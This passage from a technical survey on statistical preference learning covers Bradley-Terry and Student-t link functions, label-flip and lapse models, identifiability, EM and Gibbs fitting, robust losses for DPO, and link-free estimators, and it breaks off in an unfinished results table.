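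Ji and colleagues applied the test to Chinese firms' decisions to file patents, measuring each firm's size by its value added in the previous year. The surprising choice is for a very large firm to file no patent. The test rejected a thin tail at the 1% level in both 2014 and 2015 for every k of 50 or more. They conclude that rare but large shocks influence the decision to innovate.

Their figures also give a rough estimate of how heavy the tail is. The tail index, which is the reciprocal of the power, was 0.854 for the size of all firms in 2015 and 0.786 for those without patents. The corresponding powers are 1.17 and 1.27, and the difference between them gives a ν of about 0.10. A firm ten times as large is then only about a fifth less likely to go without a patent. The 95% interval for the difference between the two indices is 0.035 to 0.109, which excludes the zero difference that a constant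 floor would imply, but not by a wide margin. A logistic model in which the choice depends weakly on the logarithm of firm size would produce the same pattern. Because firm size spans several orders of magnitude, this seems at least as plausible as noise with a tenth of a degree of freedom.

### Recovering the error rate along with the reward

An analyst who assumes a logistic link can recover both the reward and the error rate from choice data. For example, if the reward has one feature with a weight of 1 and there are no errors, people choose the better option 73.1% of the time when the feature differs by 1 and 88.1% when it differs by 2. Flipping 5% of the labels lowers these shares to 70.8% and 84.3%. Each share's excess over one half shrinks by a tenth, so the ratio of the excesses stays at 1.65. The analyst can calculate the weight from that ratio, and then the flip rate from the size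 of the excesses.

Duan, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes*, worked out exactly when this is possible in a more general model, which has an intercept and separate error rates, a for a true "no" and b for a true "yes". Neither rate can depend on the features.

The data alone cannot show that most labels are right. Reversing the sign of the reward and changing the error rates from a and b to 1 − b and 1 − a leaves every probability the same. (The paper gives this swap without exchanging the two rates, which works only if they are equal.) Error rates of 5% and 10% with one reward therefore fit exactly as well as rates of 90% and 95% with the opposite reward. Requiring a + b to be less than 1 excludes the second solution, but this is an assumption about the annotators that the analyst cannot check from their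 choices.

Given that requirement, Duan and colleagues prove that the weights and both error rates are identifiable if and only if one of these conditions holds:

- One feature has a non-zero weight and takes at least four values.
- Two features have non-zero weights, and at least one of them takes three or more values.
- Three features have non-zero weights, even if each takes only two values.

The proof assumes that every combination of feature values can occur. Counting parameters would give a misleading answer about whether they are identifiable. In a medical example with three yes-or-no risk factors, the data provide seven independent proportions and the model has six parameters, but the parameters are identifiable only if all three risk factors matter.

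If no feature matters, the choice shares are constant and any mixture of errors and preferences fits them. Small weights cause a milder version of this problem because lapses and smaller rewards have nearly the same effect on pairs with similar features, as in the sports data described earlier. A weight of 1 with 20% lapses gives a share of 68.5% at a feature difference of 1, while a weight of 0.8 with no lapses gives 69.0%. At a difference of 4, the shares separate to 88.6% and 96.1%.

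The lapse rate can be identified only if the link is known. If the link is unknown, as in Kallus's theorem, the analyst can treat lapses as part of its shape, because over a bounded range a link with lapses is another increasing function. The reward is still identifiable up to scale, but the lapse rate is not. The data imply only that it is at most twice the smallest observed choice share.

### Noisy choosers and people who disagree

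Kallus interprets the noise as individual variation around a common average reward. This gives the average reward a meaning even when people have different tastes, but it makes the noise scale ambiguous. Suppose the average gap between two answers is 1. If everyone has this gap and the noise difference is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, 84% of people choose the answer with the higher average reward. The share is also 84% if individual gaps vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.8 and each person's noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, because the combined standard deviation is again 1.

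One answer per person cannot distinguish these cases, as McFadden observed, but asking each person the same question twice can. If the noise is fresh each time, 73% of people give the same answer both times in the first case and 84% do in the second. Annotators who remember their first answer will look more consistent than this, so the second question needs to come long enough after the first for them to forget it.

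The ambiguity is more serious when people disagree more about some prompts than others. Suppose the noise still has a standard deviation of 1, and everyone has a gap of 1 on one prompt. On another prompt, the average gap is 2, but individual gaps vary with a standard deviation of 1.73. The combined standard deviation on the second prompt is then 2, so 84% of people choose the better answer on both prompts. A single-index model must give the two prompts the same gap, although the average gap is twice as large on the second. Kallus's theorem does not cover this case because it requires the noise to have the same distribution for every prompt and every pair of answers.

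Comparisons between annotators have the same problem. If one annotator's fitted weights are all half as large as another's, the first annotator may be twice as noisy or care half as much about every feature. If the ratio varies from feature to feature, noise alone cannot explain it, and the annotators must have different tastes.

### Finding individual flipped labels

Knowing the error rate does not tell an analyst which labels are wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, where they propose a method for down-weighting or reversing doubtful comparisons, first calculate how well any method could do. Suppose that the true reward is known, that there is one label for each comparison, and that any label is as likely to be flipped as not. The best rule is to call a label flipped when it contradicts the reward. This rule errs with probability

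1 / (1 + exp(|gap|)),

which is the Bradley-Terry probability that a person sincerely chooses the worse option. A sincere but surprising choice leaves exactly the same record as a flipped ordinary one. The error is 50% at a tie, 27% at a gap of 1 and 0.7% at a gap of 5.

When flips are rarer, it takes stronger evidence to conclude that a label was flipped. If 5% of labels are flipped, a label that contradicts the reward is more likely flipped than sincere only if the reward gap exceeds ln 19, or about 2.9. Below that gap, the rule with the fewest errors flags nothing and misses every flip. If annotators err independently, a second annotator's label would not help, because it could only add information about the reward, which is already known.

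Finding every flip requires larger gaps in larger datasets. With 10,000 comparisons, each with a gap of 5, the best rule under equal odds makes about 67 mistakes on average. With gaps of ln 10,000, or about 9.2, it makes about one. Luo and colleagues prove that if every gap in a dataset of n comparisons exceeds ln n by some fixed percentage, the probability of classifying all the labels correctly tends to one as n grows. If a fixed share of the gaps stays below some bound, that probability tends to zero for every method.

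Their error formula extends to other links by using each link's probability of choosing the worse option in place of the logistic one. Under the Cauchy link, this probability falls only as one over the gap. Reducing the expected number of mistakes in 10,000 comparisons to one would require gaps of about 4,000, compared with 9.2 under the logistic link. For larger datasets, the gap required to keep that number at one grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. The heavy tail that limits a flipped label's influence on the reward also makes the flip much harder to identify.

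## Computing the estimates

The tail of the noise also affects how hard the estimate is to find. With Gaussian or Gumbel noise and a linear reward, the log-likelihood has a single peak, and any method that keeps moving uphill will reach it. The log-likelihood can have several peaks if the noise is Student-t or the model includes lapses, and a search that starts in the wrong place can stop at a peak that reverses the sign of the reward.

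### Why logistic and probit fits are easy

A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. The logarithm of the logistic link is concave in the gap t because its second derivative, −F(t)(1 − F(t)), is negative everywhere. The gap θ·x is linear in the weights θ, so each comparison's contribution is concave in θ, and so is the sum.

The same argument works for any noise difference whose density has a concave logarithm, because the cumulative distribution then has a concave logarithm too. Gaussian noise qualifies because the logarithm of its density is a downward parabola. John Pratt proved in 1981 that the log-likelihood is concave for answers on an ordered scale, of which a two-way choice is the simplest case.

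Student-t noise does not. In its lower tail F(t) is proportional to |t| to the power −ν, so

log F(t) ≈ constant − ν log|t|.

The second derivative of the right-hand side is ν/t², which is positive, so the curve is convex. Under the Cauchy link, a comparison's contribution to the log-likelihood is convex whenever the model gives the recorded choice a probability below 37%. With 10% lapses, the threshold is 22%. The log-likelihood can therefore be a sum of concave and convex terms, which can have more than one peak.

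### Two peaks in the 103 comparisons

The earlier example of 100 ordinary comparisons and three strange ones has two peaks under both robust models.

| Model | Higher peak: weight | Log-likelihood | Lower peak: weight | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy, unit scale | 1.11 | −67.9 | −0.014 | −70.5 |
| Logistic with 10% lapses | 1.61 | −59.0 | −0.022 | −70.4 |

The valley between the peaks is at a weight of about 0.09 for the Cauchy model and 0.05 for the lapse model. Zero, a common starting point, is below both, so a search that moves uphill in small steps from there ends at the lower peak. At zero, the model gives every choice the same probability, and the three strange comparisons pull the weight down five times as hard as the other hundred pull it up.

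The usual advice is to start the search from an ordinary logistic fit. The University of Edinburgh's *A robust logistic regression model*, a course note by Iain Murray and Arno Onken, derives the lapse model, notes that its loss is not convex, and suggests this start to anyone worried about doing worse than logistic regression. It does protect against that, because the search can only improve on its initial likelihood. But the logistic weight for all 103 comparisons is −0.02, and a search started there goes to the wrong peak.

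A logistic fit that limits the feature differences gives a better starting point. If the analyst reduces the three differences of 100 to 5 for this preliminary fit only, the fitted weight is 0.64, and a search from there reaches the higher peak for both robust models. The analyst can also run the search from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. This works well with one weight but is not guaranteed to find the highest peak with thousands.

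The example is built to be difficult, and non-convex losses often cause less trouble. *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (2016) reports simulations of linear regression with Tukey's redescending loss, in which some of the noise came from a much wider Gaussian. Gradient descent from random starting points converged exponentially fast, even when a large share of the observations were contaminated. However, the features were Gaussian, so the simulations had no values as extreme as the example's difference of 100.

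### Fitting the Student-t model by weighted regression

Liu fits the robit model with the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model as if those estimates were data. Each comparison has two hidden quantities, the utility difference and the noise level. If the analyst knew both, they could estimate the weights θ with a weighted linear regression.

Each iteration has four steps:

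1. Compute the fitted gap t for every comparison, again as chosen minus rejected.
2. Compute the weight w(t), which is the expected value of the hidden q from the formula given earlier.
3. Reconstruct the utility difference as t + s(t)/w(t), where s is the slope of log F.
4. Regress the reconstructed differences on the features, using the weights w(t), to get new values of θ.

In the Cauchy model, if a person chose an option whose utility is 5 lower than the alternative's under the current fit, the slope is 0.195 and the weight is 0.026. The reconstructed utility difference is therefore −5 + 7.56 = 2.56, which is positive, as it should be for the chosen option.

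The method is dependable because no iteration lowers the likelihood, but it can be slow. In the example with 103 comparisons, if the search starts from 1.38, the weight that fits the 100 ordinary comparisons, each iteration covers between 8% and 10% of the remaining distance to the peak. Getting within 0.005 of the peak takes about 40 iterations. Liu also gives a faster version, PX-EM, which lets the overall scale of the utilities and of the weights vary during the regression and then rescales the result. If the degrees of freedom ν are unknown, Liu adds a one-dimensional search for the value that maximizes the actual likelihood at the current θ.

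At the higher peak, the three outliers are easy to identify by their weights of 0.00005, compared with 1.21 for the 80 majority choices and 0.32 for the 20 minority choices. At the lower peak, the outliers have the highest weight, 1.19, and every other choice has a weight within 1% of 1, so an analyst who checks for outliers by looking for low weights would find none.

### Sampling instead of maximizing

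A Bayesian analysis asks for the whole distribution of plausible rewards, and the same hidden quantities make it possible to draw samples from that distribution. Krueger and colleagues use a Gibbs sampler, which redraws one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed. For the multinomial robit model with J options, one pass goes as follows:

1. For each choice, draw q from a chi-squared distribution with ν + J − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by ν plus the squared size of the current noise. (The printed algorithm leaves out this last ν, but the model requires it.) Choices with large noise get a small q.
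2. Draw ν. Its distribution has no standard form, so the sampler proposes a value from a gamma distribution and accepts or rejects it.
3. Draw each utility difference from a normal distribution, cut off so that the option the person chose still wins.
4. Draw the reward weights from a normal distribution centred on a regression weighted by q.
5. Draw the covariance matrix of the noise and rescale it to fix the unit of reward.

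The sampler draws values for the utilities and for q instead of computing choice probabilities. Given those values, the model is an ordinary linear regression. The generalised model is slower because each utility difference has its own q, which needs an extra accept-or-reject step. For the 10,000 choices among four options that Krueger and colleagues simulated, this adds 30,000 steps to every pass.

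They ran one chain of 100,000 passes, discarded the first half as warm-up and kept every tenth draw after that, leaving 5,000 draws. They checked convergence with the potential scale reduction factor, which is designed to compare chains that started in different places. With one chain it can only compare parts of the same run, so it may miss a second peak that the chain never reached.

Sampling has an advantage when there are two peaks, because it weighs them by area rather than height. In the Cauchy example, the lower peak is so narrow that it holds less than 1% of the probability under a flat prior. But a chain that starts at zero moves in steps of about 0.006 and has to cross the valley at 0.09, so it may take a long time to leave that peak.

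Roy (2012), in *Convergence rates for MCMC algorithms for a robust Bayesian binary regression model*, studied two samplers for the two-option robit model. The second adds a simple step to each pass of the first and requires almost no extra computation. Roy proved that under certain conditions both converge geometrically, meaning that the distance from the target distribution shrinks at least exponentially with the number of passes. This justifies standard errors for the averages the sampler produces, which an analyst can use to decide when to stop the chain.

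The result does not establish how close to 1 the factor is, and a factor of 0.9999 would still mean very slow progress. *Convergence properties of Gibbs samplers for Bayesian probit regression with proper priors* (2016), which proves geometric convergence for a probit sampler, calls Roy's conditions "rather restrictive" and attributes them to the greater complexity of the Student-t model.

### Probabilities for longer menus

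With Gumbel noise, the probability of choosing option j from a menu of any length is the softmax formula,

P(j) = exp(r(j)) / Σ exp(r(k)),

where the sum runs over all options. A computer needs one exponential per option. For other noise that is independent across options, with density g and cumulative distribution G, the probability is a single integral over the utility u of the chosen option:

P(j) = ∫ g(u − r(j)) Π G(u − r(k)) du.

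The product runs over the other options. The integral has no closed form for Student-t noise, but it is one-dimensional for a menu of any length, so standard numerical integration can evaluate it.

Most multinomial robit models allow correlated noise, which makes choice probabilities harder to compute because the integral then has J − 1 dimensions. To predict choices, Krueger and colleagues draw the noise many times and count how often each option is chosen. For an option with a true probability of 1%, 10,000 draws give a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of the probability. The count also changes in jumps as the rewards vary, so it gives an optimizer no useful gradient.

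Dubey and colleagues maximize a likelihood directly, so they need probabilities at every step. They break the high-dimensional problem into pairs of outcomes and simulate each remaining integral one variable at a time. According to Krueger and colleagues, Dubey and colleagues could not derive a formula for the gradient and approximated it numerically, which takes at least one extra evaluation of the likelihood for every parameter.

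### Heavy-tailed losses for neural rewards

Developers of language models mostly train on pairs, so they avoid these integrals. They have also given up concavity already, because the logistic loss is convex in the reward gap but not in the internal weights of a neural network. Changing the link then means changing one line of code, from the negative logarithm of the logistic function to

loss = −log F(gap).

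The Cauchy link is 1/2 + arctan(t)/π, and the link with two degrees of freedom is also simple:

F(t) = 1/2 + t / (2√(2 + t²)).

For large negative gaps, both formulas subtract two nearly equal numbers and lose precision. The equivalent forms arctan(1/|t|)/π and 1/(R(R + |t|)), with R = √(2 + t²), avoid this. Other whole numbers of degrees of freedom also give elementary formulas, though longer ones. Fractional values generally require the incomplete beta function, but the derivative of F is always the Student-t density.

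The same substitution works in DPO. Solving the policy formula in the previous section for the reward gives

reward = β log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels when the two answers to one prompt are compared, so the gap depends only on the two models' probabilities. This derivation does not use the link F, so any F can turn the gap into a loss. Anyone comparing links at the same β should first match their slopes at zero, because a difference in slope also changes the effective β. At zero, the unit-scale Cauchy link has a slope of 0.318 and the logistic link has a slope of 0.25.

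The estimates are difficult to compute when the model gets some pairs badly wrong. The table gives the slope of log F, which measures how strongly one comparison pulls on its own gap. All links except the lapse link are on the common scale. The last column gives the number of small gradient steps needed to bring a gap of −10 back to zero, relative to the logistic link, if no other comparison affects the gap.

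| Link | Pull at a tie | Chosen option worse by 5 | Worse by 10 | Relative number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Student-t, two degrees of freedom | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 2.7 |
| Cauchy | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 4.9 |
| Logistic with 10% lapses | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.0008 | 112 |

This matters little at the start of DPO training, when the trained model is usually a copy of the reference model and every gap is therefore zero, but it becomes a problem soon after. Suppose that longer answers win most comparisons and the network soon learns to reward length. The comparisons in which people rightly preferred a short answer then have large negative gaps. Under the logistic loss, their gradients stay large until the network learns the exception, but under the lapse loss their gradients are almost zero, and the network may never learn it.

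One response is to train with the logistic loss first and switch to the robust loss later, or to begin with a very small lapse rate and raise it. But a large network trained for long enough can memorize individual labels, including flipped ones. The flipped pairs then have positive gaps, so the robust loss on them is low. The switch has to come after the network has learned the real exceptions and before it has memorized the errors, and there may be no such point in training.

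### Random flips can defeat every convex loss

A well-known argument for accepting these difficulties comes from *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009), which studies boosting, a method that builds a classifier as a weighted sum of simpler ones. Its theorem covers any loss that is convex, smooth and never increasing in the gap, slopes downward at zero, and approaches zero for large positive gaps. The logistic and probit losses meet these conditions. For every such loss and every flip rate below one half, there is a dataset that a linear rule classifies perfectly when no labels are flipped, but minimizing the loss with flipped labels produces a classifier that gets half of the examples wrong.

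The dataset has four examples and two features. If each example is treated as a comparison, the better option's features minus the worse one's equal (1, 0) in one pair, (γ, 5γ) in another, and (γ, −γ) in the other two, where γ is a small number that depends on the loss and the flip rate. A reward equal to the first feature orders all four pairs correctly.

With γ = 0.02 and 10% of labels flipped, the logistic fit to unlimited data has weights of about 2.5 and 9.3. The last two pairs then have a gap of −0.14, so the fit gets both wrong. A large first weight would correct them, but it would also greatly increase the loss from the flipped labels on the first pair. The fitted first weight is therefore small, and the fit depends mostly on the second feature, which raises the gap for the pair with 5γ but makes it negative for the pairs with −γ.

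The robust links do better on these data. The Cauchy loss on the flipped labels grows only with the logarithm of the gap, so the first weight can rise to about 110. The model then orders all four pairs correctly. If γ is below about 0.00001, the Cauchy model's best fit also gets the ordering wrong. A flip link with the correct rate of 10% orders the pairs correctly for every γ, because it fits the data perfectly once all four gaps are large and positive.

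The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It concerns the order of the options, not the size of the reward, and it shows that a bad dataset exists for each loss, but not that such datasets are common. Its requirement that the model have no intercept does suit preference data, because pairwise models normally have none.

The theorem's main restriction is that it covers only linear rules. Long and Servedio explain that a linear rule has to choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses, while an unrestricted function could give every error the same small loss. In the example, an unrestricted reward would order every pair correctly, with a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the linear model class and not the convex loss. The theorem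 is therefore a weak argument against the logistic loss for neural rewards, although those rewards would still be too small.

A flexible model needs more data, as van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) point out in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. They instead keep the linear rule and change the loss to 1 − t, which they call the unhinged loss. It is convex, but it falls without limit as the gap grows, so the theorem does not apply. The penalty for a flipped label exactly cancels the gain from a correct one, so random flips shrink the fitted weights without changing their direction. Apart from scaling and added constants, it is the only convex loss for which the two always cancel.

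The fitted weights are proportional to the average feature difference between chosen and rejected options, so they are easy to compute. Using the average also makes them very sensitive to outliers with extreme features, even though the loss resists random flips. In the 103 comparisons, the differences add up to 60 for the 100 ordinary ones and −300 for the other three, so the fitted weight is negative.

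Another reply was to give up convexity. Ding and Vishwanathan (2010), in *t-logistic regression*, replaced the exponential function in logistic regression with one that has a power-law tail. With their tail parameter at 2, the link works out as

F(t) = 1 / (1 + √(1 + t²/4) − t/2),

which falls as one over the gap, like the Cauchy link. They report that the method tolerates label noise and, unlike other non-convex methods, is "fairly robust" to its starting values.

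Van Rooyen and colleagues compared the three approaches on Long and Servedio's dataset with γ = 0.5, training linear rules on 800 examples in each of 125 trials. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − t), represents the usual convex losses. The table shows the average share of test examples each rule misclassified.

| Labels flipped | Hinge | t-logistic | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
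| 20% | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The heavy tail helps here but fails once flipped labels are common. Results on ordinary datasets were mixed. With 40% of labels flipped, t-logistic regression had an error rate of 24% on a dataset of irises, compared with 35% for the hinge loss. On a housing dataset, t-logistic regression again had an error rate of 24%, compared with only 14% for the hinge loss.

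A heavy tail slows the growth of the loss but does not stop it. In *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences*, Amid, Warmuth and colleagues also replace the logarithm with a function that stays finite when the predicted probability reaches zero. At one typical setting, the loss on a single example cannot exceed 2.5, compared with 3.0 under the model with 10% lapses.

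## Learning rewards without naming the noise distribution

Most of the methods so far assume a distribution for the noise or a form for the errors. An analyst who doesn't trust any such assumption can estimate the link function along with the reward, or use a method whose result doesn't depend on the link. These alternatives usually need more data than a logistic fit, so they are worth using only if the logistic fit gives badly wrong results when its link is incorrect.

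### What a logistic fit recovers when the link is wrong

In one special case, a logistic fit recovers the rewards correctly except for their scale. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features with true weights θ*, and all comparisons share one increasing link of any shape. Let x be the features of option A minus those of option B, so the true reward gap is θ*·x. If the average of x among comparisons with the same gap is proportional to that gap, a logistic fit to unlimited data gives θ* times a positive constant. This condition holds when the distribution of x has elliptical contours centred on zero, as a zero-mean Gaussian does. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, credit Brillinger with the corresponding result for ordinary linear regression.

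The proof for the logistic case starts with any candidate weights θ and replaces each fitted gap θ·x with its average over comparisons that have the same true gap. Choices depend on x only through the true gap, and the logistic loss is convex in the fitted gap, so by Jensen's inequality the replacement cannot raise the average loss. Under the condition on x, the averaged gap is a constant times the true gap, so some multiple of θ* fits at least as well as θ. The argument requires the fitted loss to be convex but doesn't require this of the true link, so it covers a logistic fit to choices with Cauchy noise. It does not cover a Cauchy fit to choices with logistic noise, because the Cauchy loss is not convex.

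If the estimated direction is right, every reward gap between options is off by the same factor. The estimate therefore ranks the options correctly. It also gives the correct policy for maximizing reward within a fixed limit on drift, because that policy does not depend on the scale of the reward.

Real features rarely have an elliptical distribution, and a logistic fit can then get their relative weights wrong. Suppose that people give a unit of clarity and a unit of detail a weight of 1 each, but choose at random 10% of the time. In half of the comparisons the answers differ only by 1 unit of clarity, and in the other half only by 5 units of detail. The better answer wins 70.8% of the first kind and 94.4% of the second. A logistic fit therefore gives clarity a weight of 0.89 and detail a weight of 0.56, which makes a unit of clarity seem worth 57% more than a unit of detail. With Cauchy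 noise on the common scale instead of random choices, the figure would be 85%.

The choice of pairs can affect the fitted rewards even if each option has its own free reward. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit minimizes the average KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the link is wrong, two analysts who ask the same people about different pairs will get different rewards.

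They may even get different rankings. Suppose again that people lapse 10% of the time. Answer X is 5 better than a baseline answer, and the data compare X only with the baseline. Answer Y is 4 better than the baseline, and the data link Y to the baseline through a chain of three intermediate answers, with each step in the chain worth 1. The Bradley-Terry fit puts X at 2.82 and Y at four steps of 0.89, or 3.54. It wrongly ranks Y above X, and collecting more comparisons of the same pairs does not correct the error.

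Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the theorem on synthetic data. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry probabilities so that no Bradley-Terry model fitted them exactly, but the closest one stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the rewards fitted to the altered data were at least as close to that model's rewards as those fitted to the unaltered data. But the fitted choice probabilities were wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered data.

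The same paper describes a way to collect data that makes the Bradley-Terry model exactly right, whatever noise people have. For each prompt, the developer draws the preferred answer from one source and, independently, the rejected answer from another. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities with which the two sources produce an answer, the odds that A is the preferred member of a given pair are

p₊(A) p₋(B) / (p₊(B) p₋(A)).

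This is a Bradley-Terry model with reward log(p₊/p₋). A developer who always labels a strong model's answer as better than a weak model's meets the condition, but one who creates the preferred answer by editing the rejected one probably does not. The learned reward describes the two sources, not anyone's utility.

### Estimating weights with an unknown link

Econometricians have worked on the unknown link since the 1970s. Charles Manski's 1975 maximum score method chooses the weights that correctly predict the winner in the most comparisons. It assumes only that the noise difference has a median of zero for every pair of options, so the better option wins more than half the time. The noise may otherwise differ in shape and size from pair to pair.

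The method learns from trade-offs between clarity and detail. If most people choose an answer that is 3 units clearer over one that is 2 units more detailed, 3 units of clarity are worth more than 2 of detail. Enough such comparisons determine the ratio of the two weights, whereas the clarity-only and detail-only comparisons above cannot determine it without a known link.

Because these assumptions are so weak, the method's error shrinks slowly as data are added. Kallus reviews the theory, including Kim and Pollard's (1990) result that the error shrinks as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a method whose error shrinks as n^(−1/2). The number of correct predictions also changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Horowitz's smoothed version (1992) replaces each jump with an S-shaped curve that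 steepens as the data grow. If the noise distribution has s smooth derivatives, the error shrinks as n^(−s/(2s+1)), which is n^(−2/5) for s = 2.

Faster learning requires assuming a single-index model, in which all comparisons share one link. Aaron Han's 1987 rank correlation method pairs a comparison that the first-listed option won with one that the first-listed option lost. It chooses the weights that most often give the won comparison the larger fitted gap. The method compares gaps of every size with one another, while maximum score uses only the sign of each gap. Robert Sherman proved in 1993 that the method's error shrinks as n^(−1/2).

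Roger Klein and Richard Spady proposed a more precise method in the same year. For each candidate set of weights, it estimates the link by averaging the choices in comparisons with similar fitted gaps, then uses that link to compute the likelihood. In large samples, its estimates have the lowest variance that any regular method can reach without knowing the link.

Leaving the link free also protects against the wrong choices in the example with 103 comparisons. With one feature and an unknown link, the data can determine only the sign of the weight. A positive sign predicts 80 of the 103 choices correctly and a negative sign 23, so maximum score picks the positive sign. Reversing that result would take 61 strange comparisons.

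A likelihood with a free link does nearly as well. If the link must be symmetric and increasing, the best fit with a positive weight gives the higher option a 78% chance in all 103 comparisons, because the link cannot fall as the gap grows. Its log-likelihood is −54.7, compared with −69.3 for the best fit with a negative weight. Fourteen strange comparisons would reverse the weight's sign. Under the lapse model, the most resistant of the models compared earlier, seven were enough to make a weight of zero fit better than the original weight.

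### Three learners for language models

The econometric methods were designed mainly for rewards that are linear in a few features. Kallus adapts them to language models by using DPO's expression for the reward and leaving the link function unknown, so the reward can be as complicated as the model. He proposes three learners, whose guarantees require the identification condition discussed earlier or a stronger form of it.

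The profiled learner finds the best increasing link for each candidate model, following a 1983 method by Stephen Cosslett. It sorts the comparisons by fitted gap. Wherever a group has a lower win rate than the neighbouring group with a smaller gap, it merges the two and assigns both their average win rate. It then holds this link fixed, takes several gradient steps on the language model, and refits the link. Kallus proves that the ideal version, which fully optimizes both parts, converges to the right policy, but gives no convergence rate.

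The orthogonalised learner is based on Klein and Spady's method. Small errors in the estimated link affect the policy only through their squares and products, so they do not slow the learning if the link is smooth enough. The learner's loss cannot distinguish a reward from its negative, because the estimated link is free to slope downwards. The sign has to come from a separate check of whether fitted gaps and choices are positively correlated.

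The ranking learner builds on Han's method and does not estimate a link at all. Write g for the fitted gap of the chosen answer over the rejected one. DPO's loss for a single comparison is log(1 + e^(−g)). The practical ranking learner takes two comparisons i and j at a time and uses

log(1 + e^(−(g_i + g_j))).

Kallus's theorem applies to Han's original criterion, which counts correctly ordered pairs. The practical loss replaces the count with a logistic curve, and so reintroduces part of the assumption the method was meant to avoid.

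For one class of complicated rewards, the proven bound on the error shrinks as n^(−1/4) for the orthogonalised learner and n^(−1/12) for the ranking learner, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the orthogonalised learner and about 4,000 times as much for the ranking learner. The bounds are only upper limits on the error, so the ranking learner may do much better in practice.

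Kallus tested all three learners against DPO on simulated choices with the link

F(t) = ½σ(4(t − s)) + ½σ(4(t + s)),

where σ is the logistic function and s controls how far the link departs from it. It is as if half of the annotators gave the first answer a bonus of s and the other half gave the same bonus to the second.

The synthetic experiment had prompts with 20 Gaussian features, 10 possible answers and a small neural network as the policy. There were 1,000 runs of 1,000 comparisons each. With s = 0, where the logistic link is correct, all the methods did well. As s rose to 1.5, DPO and the ranking learner got worse, though the ranking learner declined somewhat less than DPO when s was small. The profiled learner's reward barely changed with s but was lower than that of the orthogonalised learner, which did best at every s.

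The other experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. It generated two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, a separate reward model scored them, and the same family of links turned the scores into simulated choices. Again DPO got worse as s grew and the new learners degraded less, but their relative order changed. The ranking learner was the most stable, while the profiled and orthogonalised learners were noisy, even though both included a 5% share of the logistic link to stabilise them. The experiment had only four replications, and Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively.

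The link used in both experiments is wrong in a very different way from a Student-t link. With s = 1.5, the better answer wins only 56% of the time at a gap of 1, but 94% at a gap of 2 and 99.9% at a gap of 3. Choices are almost random at small gaps and almost certain at large ones. With heavy tails or lapses, unexpected choices persist even at large gaps. The experiments show that a free link can correct a bad assumption about small gaps, but they don't test how well these learners handle unexpected choices at large gaps.

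### Refitting the link of a ranking

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) used a Cauchy link to generate data. Its method resembles the profiled learner but gives each player or option its own reward. It starts from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, replaces the logistic link with the best increasing one, refits the rewards with the new link, and repeats. No step raises the error on the training data, but refitting the rewards is generally a non-convex problem, so the method may not find the best fit.

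The synthetic data had between 25 and 400 players whose strengths followed a standard normal distribution. Each pair played 25 matches, and the models learned from 90% of the pairs and predicted the rest. Yamasaki chose the number of updates by cross-validation, since too many led to overfitting, and ran 1,000 trials of each design. The table gives Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between predicted and actual winners in which 1 is perfect.

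| Players | Bradley-Terry | Isotonic Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.783 | 0.796 |
| 50 | 0.790 | 0.802 |
| 200 | 0.795 | 0.802 |

The gains are consistent but small, and part of them comes from predicting ties. An increasing link can be flat at 50% for a range of small strength gaps, and the model then predicts a tie for those pairs. Yamasaki suggests that this improves the score. The design was also a mild test of heavy tails, because fewer than 1% of pairs had a strength gap above 4. The comparison did not include a model fitted with the correct Cauchy link, which would have shown how much improvement was possible.

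On real results from football, baseball and tennis, the isotonic model usually ranked competitors better than Bradley-Terry did. For football and baseball, its win probabilities were better only when there was little training data. Yamasaki's analysis of the synthetic data suggests that this gain came from reducing overfitting rather than from correcting a wrong link function. For tennis, with 457 players, its win probabilities were better over a wider range of training set sizes.

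A free link is least informative about the tail. If the favourite won every match above some gap, the isotonic link gives it a 100% chance of winning there, so a later upset has probability zero and an infinite logarithmic loss. Yamasaki mainly used squared error for this reason. A Student-t or lapse model makes a definite prediction about gaps larger than any in the data, though it may be wrong.

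### Using only who wins

If a developer can ask for new comparisons during training, they don't need to specify the link. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) trains a policy by changing its parameters slightly in a random direction and asking a judge to compare the old and new behaviour several times. It then moves the parameters towards the version that won most comparisons. The method assumes that the link is smooth, symmetric and increasing, with a positive slope at zero, which allows for both heavy tails and constant-rate lapses. A steeper slope at zero makes learning faster.

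They tested it on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with simulated judges. Some judges had a logistic link and others a linear one, whose probability rises in a straight line until it reaches 100%. ZPG, their earlier method, uses a logistic link to convert preferences into reward gaps. The table gives the average final return over 50 random seeds.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
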